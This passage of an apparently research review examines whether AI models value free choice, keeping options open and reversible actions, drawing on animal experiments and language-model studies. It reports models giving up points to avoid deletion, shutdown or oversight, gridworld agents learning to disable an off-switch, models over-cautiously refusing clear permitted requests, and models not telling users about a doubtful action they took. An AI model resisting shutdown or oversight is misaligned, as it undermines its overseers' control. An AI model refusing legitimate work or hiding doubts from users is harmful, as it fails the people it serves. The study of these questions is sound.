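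Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, asked GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and then to rate Putin as a leader. In half of the runs, they told the model that it could "freely choose" which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. In the other half, they demanded that kind. In control runs, the essay was on a neutral subject. They did 900 runs, 150 for each combination of essay type and choice condition. Before the rating, they told the model not to base its answers on the essay.

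The essays still shifted the ratings, and the shift was larger when the prompt had mentioned a choice. Compared with the control runs, a favourable essay raised the rating by 0.95 standard deviations when the prompt didn't mention a choice and by 1.24 when it did. A hostile essay lowered the rating by 0.81 and 1.09 respectively. Mentioning a choice therefore added a little under 0.3 standard deviations to the shift in each direction.

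People similarly tend to shift their opinions much more toward an argument they agreed to write than toward one they were ordered to write. Lehr and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that GPT-4o has something like a human self. To check one alternative explanation, they had another model rate the essays, and found that differences in quality or tone didn't explain the effect.

There are simpler explanations, though. Language models learn from text in which people defend what they chose and disown what they had to do, and a model can imitate this without having a self. The two prompts also differed in tone, since one was a polite request and the other an order. Most of the shift happened without any mention of choice, probably because a language model's output tends to agree with what is already in its prompt.

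GPT-4o was not asked whether it would rather choose or be told what to choose, so this experiment doesn't measure a preference for free choice. But it raises a doubt about the slot-machine results. Claude received both kinds of trial as text, with free trials beginning "you played" and forced trials beginning "someone else played". It may have learned differently from them because of those words. An experimenter could test this by relabelling some of Claude's own plays as someone else's.

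### Copying what people prefer

A model may also favour choice because it has read that people do. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied how readily GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 adopt human preferences they read about.

One experiment used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. The models were told that the two were worth exactly the same but that people preferred one of them. The models then chose between a lottery, which paid 10 in one currency or the other, and a sure amount in a single currency. When the sure amount was also 10, following people's preference cost nothing, and the models followed it in 37.5% of runs. When the sure amount was 5, half the lottery's value, they still followed it in 17% of runs.

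The models' copying was shallow, with little regard for the strength of the evidence. In a second experiment, the prompt said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, a choice anyone would make if the currencies were worth the same. The models still treated this as a preference for Tenits and followed it about as strongly as before. In a third experiment, the models adopted a fictitious group's attitude to losses, and did so to about the same degree whether the group had 43 members or 10,583.

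Telling a model that a preference is a bias may not stop the model from showing it. Yechiam and Tarabeih showed the models abstracts of real papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. After an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, GPT-4o gave losses 1.79 times the weight of gains, even though the abstract presented this as a bias. The figure was 1.04 after an abstract that reported hardly any bias and 1.09 with no abstract. Qwen's figures differed much less, at 1.17 and 1.05. Some of this effect probably came from the prompt, which told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract.

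These experiments put the human preference in the prompt, so they don't show how strongly a model copies findings it saw only in training. They do show that measuring how much reward a model gives up for a free choice won't rule out copying. A model that has learned that people like to choose might give up some reward for the free-choice option for that reason alone. In the currency experiments, fewer runs followed the human preference as the cost increased, so a copied preference for choice could weaken as the model has to give up more reward, just as a real one would.

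## Language models paying to enter preferred rooms

Animal welfare researchers often measure how much an animal wants something by making it harder to get. They might put food behind a weighted door and see how much weight the animal will push. In a related test, the *motivational trade-off*, the animal must weigh a reward against a risk of injury. Futurism's *Inflicting Pain* describes experiments in which researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks of varying voltage to see how much the crabs would endure before leaving their shells.

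Brown and Birch (2024) say in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* that evidence from such trade-offs has helped to change opinions about whether crabs and insects feel pain. Critics point out that a nematode worm makes simple trade-offs too. But a test of preferences only needs a penalty that the animal will try to avoid, so it doesn't have to settle what the animal feels.

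### Points against pain

The first version for language models was a short text game inspired by the hermit crab experiments, described in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024). The prompt gives the model the goal of maximizing points, and the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. In one variant, picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", with an intensity from 1 to 10 or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another, picking 2 brings pleasure. Nine models played each variant 50 times at each intensity. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model picked 3 every time.

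In at least one version of the experiment, four of the nine models mostly took the points when the intensity was low and mostly gave them up when it was high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this for pain but nearly always chose points over pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild it was.

Safety training or wording probably influenced some of the choices more than any weighing of pain against points did. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs that offered "extremely intense" pleasure, and some of its refusals in the pleasure game mentioned addictive substances. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but took the points again when the pain was "excruciating", perhaps because it didn't rank "excruciating" as worse. Keeling and colleagues also say that a model could represent how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated by it.

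Nothing happened to the models after they chose. The pain was a phrase in the prompt, and so were the points.

### Avoiding deletion to earn more points

Mikaelson and colleagues kept the game but replaced pain and pleasure with outcomes that might matter more to a model: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, deletion, human oversight and free time. They varied the intensity of each from 0 to 10 and ran every version 50 times on each of eight models.

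In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and outcome, the choices varied with the intensity to a statistically significant degree. Only the five mentioned earlier counted as coherent, which also required a sizeable effect that never reversed direction as the intensity rose. Three of the five involved deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 took the 3 points when the chance of deletion was zero and gave them up at any higher chance, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them up only when the chance reached about 50%.

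Of the five changes, only Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities was gradual. But that prompt seems to contain a copying error, because its scale runs from "no shutdown time" to the longest shutdown imaginable. So it is unclear how Gemini interpreted the numbers.

Mikaelson and colleagues also considered that the models may only have been protecting their ability to earn more points. A deleted model can't play another round, so an agent that cared only about points could still give up a few now as an instrumental strategy to avoid deletion. To test this, the researchers added "This is the FINAL round of the game" to every prompt. If the models had been protecting future points, this should have given them less reason to avoid the threats.

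Most of the results didn't fit that prediction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the 3 points less often in the final round. GPT-4o became less averse to losing computing power, as predicted, but more averse to oversight, which it started avoiding at an intensity of about 4 instead of 7.

Only GPT-5's results supported the rival explanation, and only very weakly. Its response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant in the final-round test, but that test had 10 runs per intensity instead of 50. With so few runs, an effect of exactly the original size would have given a p-value of about 0.06, which is also above the usual threshold of 0.05.

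The added sentence also removes only one instrumental reason to avoid deletion, so an aversion that persists in the final round may still be instrumental. For example, a model trained to be helpful could avoid deletion because a deleted model can't help anyone, even after the game ends.

### Four rooms of letters

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung used rewards they could deliver. They first asked Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 what they would like to talk about, 300 times each. They then put 20 letters about the most frequent themes, such as consciousness and creativity, in one room of a virtual building. Three other rooms also held 20 letters each, with coding problems in one, repetitive tasks in another and criticism of the model in the third.

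Each session began with a tour that showed the agent the first 25 words of every letter. The agent could then move between rooms, read letters, or wait. It automatically replied to each letter it read. Each room's topic changed from session to session.

There were three conditions:

- **Free exploration:** the agent could enter any room without charge.
- **Fees:** after the agent had read four letters, each entry cost 20 coins for the favoured topic, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. The agent received 200 coins to spend.
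- **Rewards:** after four letters, each entry earned 2 coins for the favoured topic, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 20 for criticism. The agent started with no coins.

Each model did ten sessions in each condition, 90 in all. Sessions lasted 20 minutes, or 10 for Sonnet 3.7, which usually stopped exploring after five or six minutes. The averages below are calculated from the published session records.

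| Model | Condition | Favoured-topic letters read | Critical letters read | Favoured topic's share of all letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Free | 4.6 | 2.0 | 42% |
| Opus 4 | Fees | 6.0 | 4.4 | 36% |
| Opus 4 | Rewards | 3.6 | 3.3 | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | Free | 9.8 | 2.3 | 55% |
| Sonnet 4 | Fees | 3.8 | 3.6 | 28% |
| Sonnet 4 | Rewards | 2.5 | 4.6 | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Free | 2.7 | 2.4 | 26% |
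| Sonnet 3.7 | Fees | 3.3 | 2.8 | 27% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Rewards | 2.3 | 5.8 | 19% |

When entry was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had named beforehand. Sonnet 3.7 read about equally from all four rooms. Fees had a large effect on Sonnet 4 and a small one on Opus 4. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold price difference could be expected to reduce demand for the expensive room almost to zero, so they interpret its continued popularity as a sign of a strong preference.

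The session records cast doubt on this interpretation because the fees hardly limited what the agents could do. In sessions with a recorded final balance, Opus 4 had an average of 154 of its 200 coins left, Sonnet 4 had 130, and Sonnet 3.7 had 173. Only one session ended with no coins. Coins bought nothing except entry, so an agent with plenty had no reason to save them. A single payment also gave access to all the letters in a room.

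The counts also include letters the agents read before the fees began. In one session, Opus 4 read four letters on its favoured topic and finished with 198 coins, so it can't have paid the 20-coin fee even once.

Coins were just as useless in the reward condition, but they strongly affected the models' behavior there. Sonnet 3.7 kept walking in and out of the criticism room, often without reading anything, and collected 1,150 coins on average. Sonnet 4 did much the same in some sessions. In one session, Opus 4 wrote that it had to resist accumulating coins, then stayed in the hallway for most of the remaining time. The models may have treated coins as valuable because they usually are in games and stories.

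Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never told the models what the coins were for or how many counted as a lot. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty. Tagliabue and Dung also acknowledge that charging models to enter a room separates the payment from the reading, but they defend this by comparing it to the weighted door, which also makes food harder to reach without making it harder to eat.

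The criticism may not have been unpleasant, either. Opus 4 wrote that the harshest letters had led to its "deepest self-awareness", and Sonnet 4 sometimes went to the criticism room for philosophical discussion when the favoured room seemed out of reach. If the two rooms offered similar things to think about, switching rooms wouldn't show that the agent had given up much.

### Finding out whether a fee is a cost

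These problems affect any attempt to measure the price of choice in a language model. Suppose having a choice adds *b* to the value of a room, and each extra coin of the fee subtracts *w*. The agent is indifferent when the extra fee is

*x* = *b*/*w*

If *b* is 0.1 and *w* is 0.01, the agent will pay up to 10 extra coins. If *w* is 0.001, it will pay up to 100, although it values the choice no more than before. An agent that doesn't care about coins will pay any fee to enter a room it even slightly prefers. Opus 4 may have kept entering the 20-coin room because it liked the letters a lot or because it hardly minded the fee.

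One simple way to check that a fee works as a cost is to offer the same room through two doors with different fees. Most models should pick the cheaper door. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between investments and found that they reliably rejected any that was worse in every respect. But a model can pass the two-door check by using the fee only as a tie-breaker, and then ignore it when the rooms differ. A stricter check is to raise the fee for the model's favourite topic until it switches to another, because the fee isn't working as a cost if the model never switches.

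Making models work to enter a room may be a better test than charging them coins. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, then made them do the one they picked. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. For the same amount of output, the models were usually more likely to pick the shorter version when the task was tedious than when it was creative, so they weren't just avoiding length.

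This difference was larger in more capable models, so an experimenter would have to check that it exists in the model under test. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues acknowledge that the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model writes, may be a poor measure of effort. That doesn't matter much when work is the requirement for entering a room, as long as the model reliably prefers less of it to more. An experimenter can actually impose the work, unlike a threatened deletion. The work has also been shown to influence choices, whereas the promised outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments failed to improve the models' writing.

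*Social Priors* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the model can also opt out of both tasks. Opting out has a fixed value of zero, so researchers can tell whether the model only likes a task less than the other or would rather not do it at all. Agents in the four-room building could also wait in the hallway, but this choice was hard to interpret because some agents waited only after wrongly concluding that they had read everything.

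An experimenter could also ask the model to rate how paying different fees would feel, then compare those ratings with the fees it pays. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rate how winning or losing sums from £0.20 to £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50, and separately choose between gambles and sure amounts over the same range of sums. If a model rates a fee as painful but pays it as readily as a trivial one, its rating of the fee is a poor guide to *w*.

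Experiments need more than one kind of fee, because measured preferences depend heavily on how the experimenter asks. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) presented eight models with the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and free time, in five prompt formats, one of which was the game that Mikaelson and colleagues used. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, only 12% of the variation between models' preferences held across formats. Hung estimates that a reliable ranking of the outcomes would take about 38 formats.

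All five formats asked about hypothetical outcomes. Hung also planned a task in which the model's behaviour would lead to losses and rewards, but didn't run it, so preferences might still be more consistent when the model has to bear the loss.

### A room with a menu

Even with a fee that works, the four-room experiment would measure how much a model values one topic over another. To measure how much it values choosing, both rooms have to offer the same letters. The *menu room* lets the model pick a letter, and the *assigned room* gives it one that it would probably have picked anyway. The experiment could work like this:

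1. The experimenter makes many sets of four letters on different topics, shows each set to the model in new runs, and records which letters it picks.
2. In the menu room, the model sees one of these sets, picks a letter and replies to it.
3. In the assigned room, the model sees a set with one letter marked, and has to reply to that one. The program draws the marked letter from the recorded picks for that set. If the model picked a letter about memory in 70% of runs, the program marks that letter 70% of the time.
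4. Entry to either room costs ten temperature conversions. The experimenter then raises the menu room's fee to find the point where the model enters each room equally often.

This is the replay method from the monkey experiments, and it may work better here. Buchanan and Foster explain that when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly with a single token, its internal scores for the options are the same every time, and only the final draw is random. The recorded picks therefore reflect the same preferences the model would have in the menu room. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, its preferences could vary between runs, so it would be safer to save the run at the door and have a copy pick the letter.

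The model also has to know that the assigned room will usually give it a letter it likes. Suppose the four letters are worth 4, 2, 2 and 0 to the model. If it expects the assigned room to pick at random, it will expect a letter worth 2 on average there and 4 from the menu. It would then have a good instrumental reason to pay for the menu, even though the letters it would actually get are equally good. The experimenter could make the model visit both rooms before the test so that it learns what to expect, then check by asking it to predict the next assigned letter.

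Because the model now has to work to enter a room, choosing a letter shouldn't take more work than being assigned one. The model could type the number of its letter in both rooms, whether it picked that letter or not. The earlier precautions for measuring how much an agent will give up to enter a room still apply: new runs for each amount of work, both room orders, and some runs in which the room where letters are assigned requires more work. The model should also be able to leave without doing any work or reading any letter.

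The experimenter needs a baseline for the number of extra conversions a model will do to enter the menu room. Suppose it will do up to 4 to enter that room, and up to 40 to read about its favourite topic instead of coding. Choosing is then worth about a tenth as much to it as the topic. If each conversion is equally aversive to the model in both tests, *w* cancels out of this ratio, so the experimenter can compare models that are averse to the work to different degrees. The comparison requires a finite maximum for the topic. If a model accepts even the largest number of conversions tested, either the numbers are too low or the model isn't averse to doing them.

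Coins could replace the conversions as the fee if the agent had a limited supply. With 60 coins and a fee of 10 per letter in the assigned room and 15 in the menu room, an agent could read six assigned letters or four that it picked itself, so choosing every letter would mean giving up two. This would work only for agents that want to keep reading, and the two Sonnet models often didn't. Running the experiment with both kinds of fee would show whether the ratio of the value of choosing to the value of the topic depends on the fee.

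## Keeping options open and preferring actions that can be undone

The experiments so far let subjects choose between having options and not having them. An animal can also show that it values an option by trying to keep it when it is about to disappear. Englund and Cronin describe how Perdue and Brown tested this with capuchin monkeys. Two icons on a screen gave the same reward on average but differed in risk. Whenever a monkey picked one icon, the other shrank, and it eventually disappeared unless the monkey picked it, which restored it to full size. The monkeys occasionally picked the icon they liked less, which kept it on the screen.

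The monkeys lost little reward by saving that icon, because it gave as much on average as the other. Animals also try their alternatives when none is about to disappear, so the result should be compared with how often the same monkeys would pick the less-liked icon if it never shrank.

### Paying to keep doors open

In *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004), 157 people played a game in which saving an option cost money. Players had 100 clicks to spend in three rooms. Each click inside a room paid a random amount, averaging 3 cents in every room. Clicking on the door to another room took the player there but paid nothing. For some players, the doors stayed open throughout. For the others, each click shrank the doors to the other two rooms by a fifteenth of their original width, so a door disappeared permanently after 15 clicks elsewhere. One click on a shrinking door restored it.

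Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for the other players. By switching, they lost about 14% of what they could have earned by staying in one room, while the other players lost about 8%. Players with vanishing doors switched more often even in the last ten clicks (1.27 times against 0.75), when they had hardly any time left to use a door they had kept open.

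But these players didn't know that the rooms paid the same, so some of the switching made sense. Shin and Ariely give the example of a player who needs 15 clicks in each room to learn what it pays. That player has to switch only twice if the doors are permanent, but at least six times if they can vanish, because the player has to keep going back to save the other rooms.

In a second experiment, 105 people had 50 clicks each. Some played a practice game first, some were told that all three rooms paid the same on average, and the rest got no information. The first two groups switched less than the third. Vanishing doors still made people switch more, and the information didn't significantly reduce this effect. But the six groups had only about 17 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction. Players who knew the averages also didn't know which room's payments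 varied most and which varied least, so they still had something to look for.

Shin and Ariely distinguish between keeping a door open for the flexibility and keeping it open to avoid a loss. Their fourth experiment gave what they call initial evidence for the second motive. If they are right, the door game and the free-choice experiments may measure different things, because a person who dislikes losing options doesn't necessarily want more of them.

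People's expectations also affect how strongly they respond to the threat of losing options. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, had 63 students play a version of the game in three casinos. According to rumour, the slot machines in one casino paid more the longer a player stayed, those in another paid less, and those in the third paid the same. In fact, payouts did not depend on how long anyone stayed. In the third casino, the threat of closing rooms raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The threat had a much larger effect in the casino where players expected their machine's payouts to fall and so expected to need another machine.

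That is how an instrumental strategy should behave. But the effect persisted in the casino where machines supposedly improved with use, even though a second room was least useful there, so usefulness may not explain all of it. Neth and colleagues also mention an experiment by Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, in which people gave up poor options more readily when the poor options were easier to tell from good ones.

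### Pigeons that gave up an option

In 1972 the psychologists Rachlin and Green found that pigeons sometimes chose to give up options. They used concurrent chains in which the free-choice side offered a small amount of food immediately or a larger amount after a delay, while the forced-choice side offered only the larger, delayed amount. When the second stage followed soon after the first, the birds tended to take the free-choice side and then the small, immediate reward. When they had to wait longer for the second stage, they tended to take the forced-choice side, which committed them to the larger reward.

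A common formula for how animals discount delayed rewards can explain this. It values an amount *A* after a delay of *D* seconds at

*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*)

where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1, the small reward is 2 seconds of access to food immediately, and the large one is 4 seconds of access after a 4-second delay. At the second stage, the small reward is worth 2 to the bird and the large one 4/5 = 0.8, so the bird takes the small one. If the second stage is still ten seconds away, the small reward is worth 2/11 = 0.18 and the large one 4/15 = 0.27. A bird that picks a side at that point does better, by its own current valuation, to remove the small reward than to leave itself the choice. With these numbers the preference reverses when the second stage is three seconds away.

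Most reinforcement learning agents would not commit themselves for this reason. They discount by a constant factor per step, so a longer wait reduces both values in the same proportion and never changes which is larger.

Hayes and colleagues (1981), in *Escape from freedom*, made the immediate reward much less tempting by cutting it to a quarter of a second of access to food. The pigeons began to wait for the larger reward even when they had a choice, but they still strongly preferred the side without the choice. Hayes and colleagues ruled out three explanations: differences in the food the birds got, a dislike of the immediate-food key when it wasn't part of a choice, and a dislike of having several keys. They concluded that whether pigeons prefer a choice depends on the kind of choice.

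In the yellow-key experiment, pigeons were slightly attracted to a stage with an extra option that they hardly ever took, while the pigeons in *Escape from freedom* avoided a stage with an extra option that they were learning not to take. A fixed bonus for having more options can't explain both results, so the claim that animals value options is wrong or at least incomplete. The appeal of an extra option seems to depend on what the option is, and a bad enough one can make the whole set less attractive. If an AI agent prefers two equally good levers to one, the experimenter should repeat the test with a tempting but poor lever before concluding that the agent likes options in general.

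### When it is useful to be able to go back

An agent that can undo an action keeps the option of doing something else. Suppose two actions bring the same reward, but the agent can undo only one of them. The reversible action is then worth more by

*U* = *q* × (*G* − *c*)

Here *q* is the probability that the agent will later be better off going back, *G* is how much it would gain by going back, and *c* is how much it would give up to do so. If *c* is greater than *G*, the agent will leave things as they are, and *U* is zero.

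| Situation | *q* | *G* | *c* | Value of being able to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may learn that another route is better | 0.10 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| The agent knows the best route but slips 1% of the time | 0.01 | 5 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Going back costs as much as it gains | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Nothing to learn and no mistakes to correct | 0 | – | – | 0 |

In the first situation, an agent that only maximizes reward should take the irreversible action if it yields more than 0.40 extra reward. As with exploration, this threshold usually shrinks as a task nears its end.

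A test for intrinsic valuation should use the condition in the last row, where the ability to go back has no use. The second door experiment came close to this condition, but its players could still look for the room whose payments they liked best. With an AI agent, the experimenter can give every route the same fixed reward, so that the agent has no reason to go back even if it learns something new or makes a mistake.

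### The box in the corner

Researchers have studied reversibility in AI agents mostly because irreversible actions can do lasting damage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small grid in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push the box to the right, which can be undone. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. A separate score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall.

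Leike and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both kinds of agent learned to take the short path without accounting for whether they could move the box back.

That doesn't show that the agents were indifferent to reversibility, because the short path also earns more reward. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same task, gives the rewards as 45 points for the short path and 43 for the longer one. The trained agents wouldn't give up 2 points to keep the box movable, but they might have given up 1.

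Leike and colleagues also discarded the worst-performing quarter of their runs. That could hide a preference for reversibility, since an agent that takes the longer path scores lower.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out another flaw in the task as a test of reversibility. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but the agent is then on the other side of the box and can't return to the exact starting position. Both paths are therefore irreversible if the agent's position counts. An experimenter has to decide what the agent should be able to restore, and then check that it can.

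Another grid in the same set has an off switch. On its way to the goal, the agent crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends, and it loses 1 point per step. By taking a longer path, it can press a button that disables the tile. An agent that presses the button earns 38 points. One that doesn't earns 42 points if it gets through and −100 if it is frozen for the full 100 steps, or about −29 on average. The A2C agents learned to press the button. The Rainbow agents didn't, because the way Rainbow learns from actions that the environment overrides led them to ignore the interruptions. The A2C agents kept their path open when this earned many more points and gave up the ability to move a box when that earned slightly more, so reward alone can explain both choices.

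### Learners that are given a preference for reversibility

Some later agents do favour reversible actions, but only because researchers built the preference in. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a network to predict which of two moments in an agent's history came first. The order is hard to predict if a door is open in one and closed in the other, because doors open and close all the time, but a whole vase always comes before a broken one. When the network predicts the order with high confidence, the step between the two moments is probably irreversible.

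Grinsztajn and colleagues used this estimate to build two agents. One loses reward for steps that look irreversible, and the other rejects such steps before taking them. In one of their tasks, the agent could reach its goal by crossing grass, which its steps ruined, or by following a stone path, which its steps didn't damage. An agent trained with ordinary PPO didn't favor the path, while one trained with the penalty stayed on it. This is close to an equal-payoff comparison, and the agent preferred the path only when the researchers added a penalty for irreversible steps.

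Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, used a stronger penalty. Once an agent enters an irreversible state, it gets a reward slightly below the worst one in the task at every step. If the worst ordinary reward is 0, the penalty is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the value of such a state is −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10. The agent also learns to ask a person for help when it is stuck. In the object-handling tasks, it needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps.

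In Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, the agent learns from an adjusted reward:

*r*′ = *r* − λ(1 − Φ)

Φ estimates how often the agent returns to its earlier state within a fixed number of steps after taking an action. In a standard task where the agent walks along the edge of a cliff, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8%. Most of the improvement came from another component, which cancels a step when it turns out much worse than expected.

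An agent like this could help calibrate a test. If λ is 0.1, it should give up 0.1 of reward to take a completely reversible step instead of a completely irreversible one. But Φ records whether the agent went back, not whether it could have. An agent with no reason to go back would gradually learn to treat reversible steps as irreversible, and its preference would disappear. For calibration, the experimenter should replace Φ with the true reversibility of each step, which is known from the rules of the task.

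*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) is the best template for a new test. It uses pairs of simulated tasks that have the same layout, rewards and penalties, and differ only in whether the agent can recover from a failure. In one pair, a robot arm moves objects near the edge of a table. An object that falls is out of reach in the irreversible version, while in the other version a shelf just below the edge catches it. A program checks whether the agent can recover from a given state by saving the simulation and searching for a way back.

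With several learning methods that train without regular resets, agents got stuck in nearly every run of the hardest irreversible version of a navigation task, and in no runs of the reversible version. This difference is partly true by definition, since an agent can't get permanently stuck if it can recover from every state. In the table task, objects left the table equally often in both versions, so there is no sign that the agents took more care when a fall was permanent. But they had little chance to learn to, because an agent that has lost its object can't keep practising.

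### Telling language models that an action is permanent

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, varied how reversible an action was and observed what language models did. In a typical task, the model was asked to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations matched that name. The model could search the records, cancel a reservation, or reply to the user. In most runs, the cancelling tool's description warned that the action was permanent. In others, it said the user's agent could undo the action at any time with a second tool, which the researchers also provided.

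Thirteen models did both versions. Four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often with the undo tool than without it when the request began with another, unambiguous record. Three acted 29 to 38 points more often with it when the search tool was described as returning only the first match. So some models held back less when they could correct a mistake.

The formula for *U* predicts this, because there was a real chance of cancelling the wrong reservation, which made it useful to be able to undo the action. The models were also choosing between acting and asking, not between two actions. The results show that reversibility can influence a language model when it risks making a mistake. They don't show whether reversibility matters to the model when there is no such risk.

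In other runs of the same experiments, only one reservation matched, so the request was clear and cancelling was the right thing to do, though the tool's description still warned that the action was permanent. Claude Opus 5.5 cancelled the reservation in all of these runs, GPT-6 astra in 98% and GPT-6.1 sol in 96%. When the search listed two matching reservations, none of the three models ever cancelled one. In one reply, Claude Opus 5.5 explained that there were two and that "cancelling can't be undone". These models evidently don't always avoid permanent actions. But they had no reversible way to carry out the request, so these runs could not have revealed a weak preference for reversible actions.

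### Two routes that pay the same

An experiment at the zero point needs two routes of the same length and reward, only one of which allows the agent to go back. For a reinforcement learning agent, it could look like this:

```
Fork
├── passage A
│   ├── exit button   → reward r
│   └── return button → back to the fork
└── passage B
    ├── exit button   → reward r
    └── return button → a one-step wait, then passage B again
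```

Passage B has a return button so that both passages offer the same number of actions. Without it, the reversible passage would have an extra action, and maximization bias or an entropy bonus could lead the agent to prefer it. For the same reason, the agent should have two buttons that do nothing during the wait in passage B. With these buttons, an agent that presses return in either passage makes two moves before it is back in a passage with an exit, and each move is a choice between two actions. An ordinary entropy bonus therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer either passage.

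1. During training, the agent has to visit both passages equally often and press every button, so that it learns what each one does.
2. In the test, it picks a passage freely. The sides and colours of the passages vary between trials.
3. The experimenter uses titration to find how much extra reward in passage B the agent gives up to be able to go back.
4. In a separate condition, going back becomes useful. One time in ten, a light in the passage shows that the other passage pays 5 more on this trial, and going back costs 1.

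The fourth step checks that the agent has understood the apparatus. In this step, an agent that cares only about reward should give up 0.40 to enter passage A, as in the table above. If it gives up 0.40 when going back is useful and nothing when it isn't, its preference for reversibility is purely instrumental. If it gives up nothing in either condition, it probably hasn't learned what the return button does, so its indifference at the zero point is weak evidence about its preferences.

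A positive result at the zero point could still be a habit from training. Training separate groups of agents in worlds where going back is more or less useful would help show whether it is, as it would for how much an agent gives up to have a choice.

The door game is also easy to adapt for AI agents. Each of two buttons gives a reward of exactly 1, switching between them forfeits one reward, and a button disappears after 15 trials without use. The agent knows all this and has nothing to gain by switching. If it still switches before the unused button disappears, and switches more often than it does when both buttons are permanent, it is giving up reward to keep an option.

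The experimenter can then let the agent bring back a vanished button for the same cost as switching to it. Letting a button vanish then doesn't reduce the agent's flexibility, so a preference for flexibility gives it no reason to save the button. An agent that still saves it probably dislikes seeing options disappear, or has learned the habit from people who do.

### Caution on the user's behalf

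Tests of language models also need to rule out the possibility that a preference for reversible actions comes from safety training. Developers have good reasons to train models to avoid irreversible steps, because deleting a file or cancelling a flight can harm the user. Leike and colleagues suggested a general bias towards reversible actions as a way to make agents safer. A model trained this way might choose the reversible route when payoffs are equal, and even when it yields somewhat less reward, without having any preference for keeping its own options open.

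The difference matters for shutdown, the example that makes people worry about option-seeking. A model trying to keep its own options open might resist being switched off, but one trying to ensure that users can reverse its actions has no reason to.

The two motives come apart if the experimenter varies who can undo the action:

| Routes on offer | Caution for the user's sake | Keeping its own options |
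|---|---|---|
| One that only the user can undo, and one that nobody can | Takes the one the user can undo | No preference |
| One that only the model can undo, before the user returns, and one that nobody can | Little or no preference | Takes the one it can undo |
| One that only the user can undo, and one that only the model can | Takes the one the user can undo | Takes the one it can undo |

In the second row, the model's chance to undo the action must expire before the user returns. Otherwise, a cautious model could choose that route so that it can undo the action if the user objects.

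The action should also change only something nobody needs, such as the position of a marker in an empty test folder. Models may still be cautious, because some hold back even when nothing is in doubt. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Mistral Large 3 acted on only 8% of clear requests with a single matching record, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23%. The researchers also added a line to the system prompt that told models not to go beyond what the user's words authorized, and to ask if something didn't fit. For 7 of 36 models, this mostly prevented actions on ambiguous requests. Another 16 also held back on clear requests, acting on at most a quarter of them.

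Caution in these models therefore seems to depend partly on wording, and words such as "permanent" and "cannot be undone" may be enough to trigger it. A better test would give the two routes meaningless names and let the model learn from a record of earlier trials which one it can undo. If the model prefers the reversible route only when the prompt describes the other as permanent, it is probably reacting to the warning.

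The models' behaviour also did not always serve the user. Acting on a doubtful request is easier to defend if the user hears about the doubt in time to reverse the action. Twelve models acted when the search displayed one reservation but reported two matches. Of these, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they used the reversible tool. They had apparently learned to act more freely when an undo tool exists, but not to tell the user that the action may need to be undone.

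Comparing the model with its earlier versions, as suggested for tracing a free-choice preference, would also help trace these preferences. If safety training caused a preference for routes that the user can undo, that preference should grow during the training. A preference for routes that only the model can undo must have come from something else if it existed before safety training.

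## Identical model copies with and without control over their rewards

In all these tests, the subject picks between two situations. Psychologists have also studied control by taking it away from one of two subjects and keeping everything else the same. The subject without control, called the *yoked subject*, receives the outcomes its partner earns, whatever it does itself. Marc-André Schulz applied this design to a language model in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (November 2026). With a language model, the two partners can start as exact copies.

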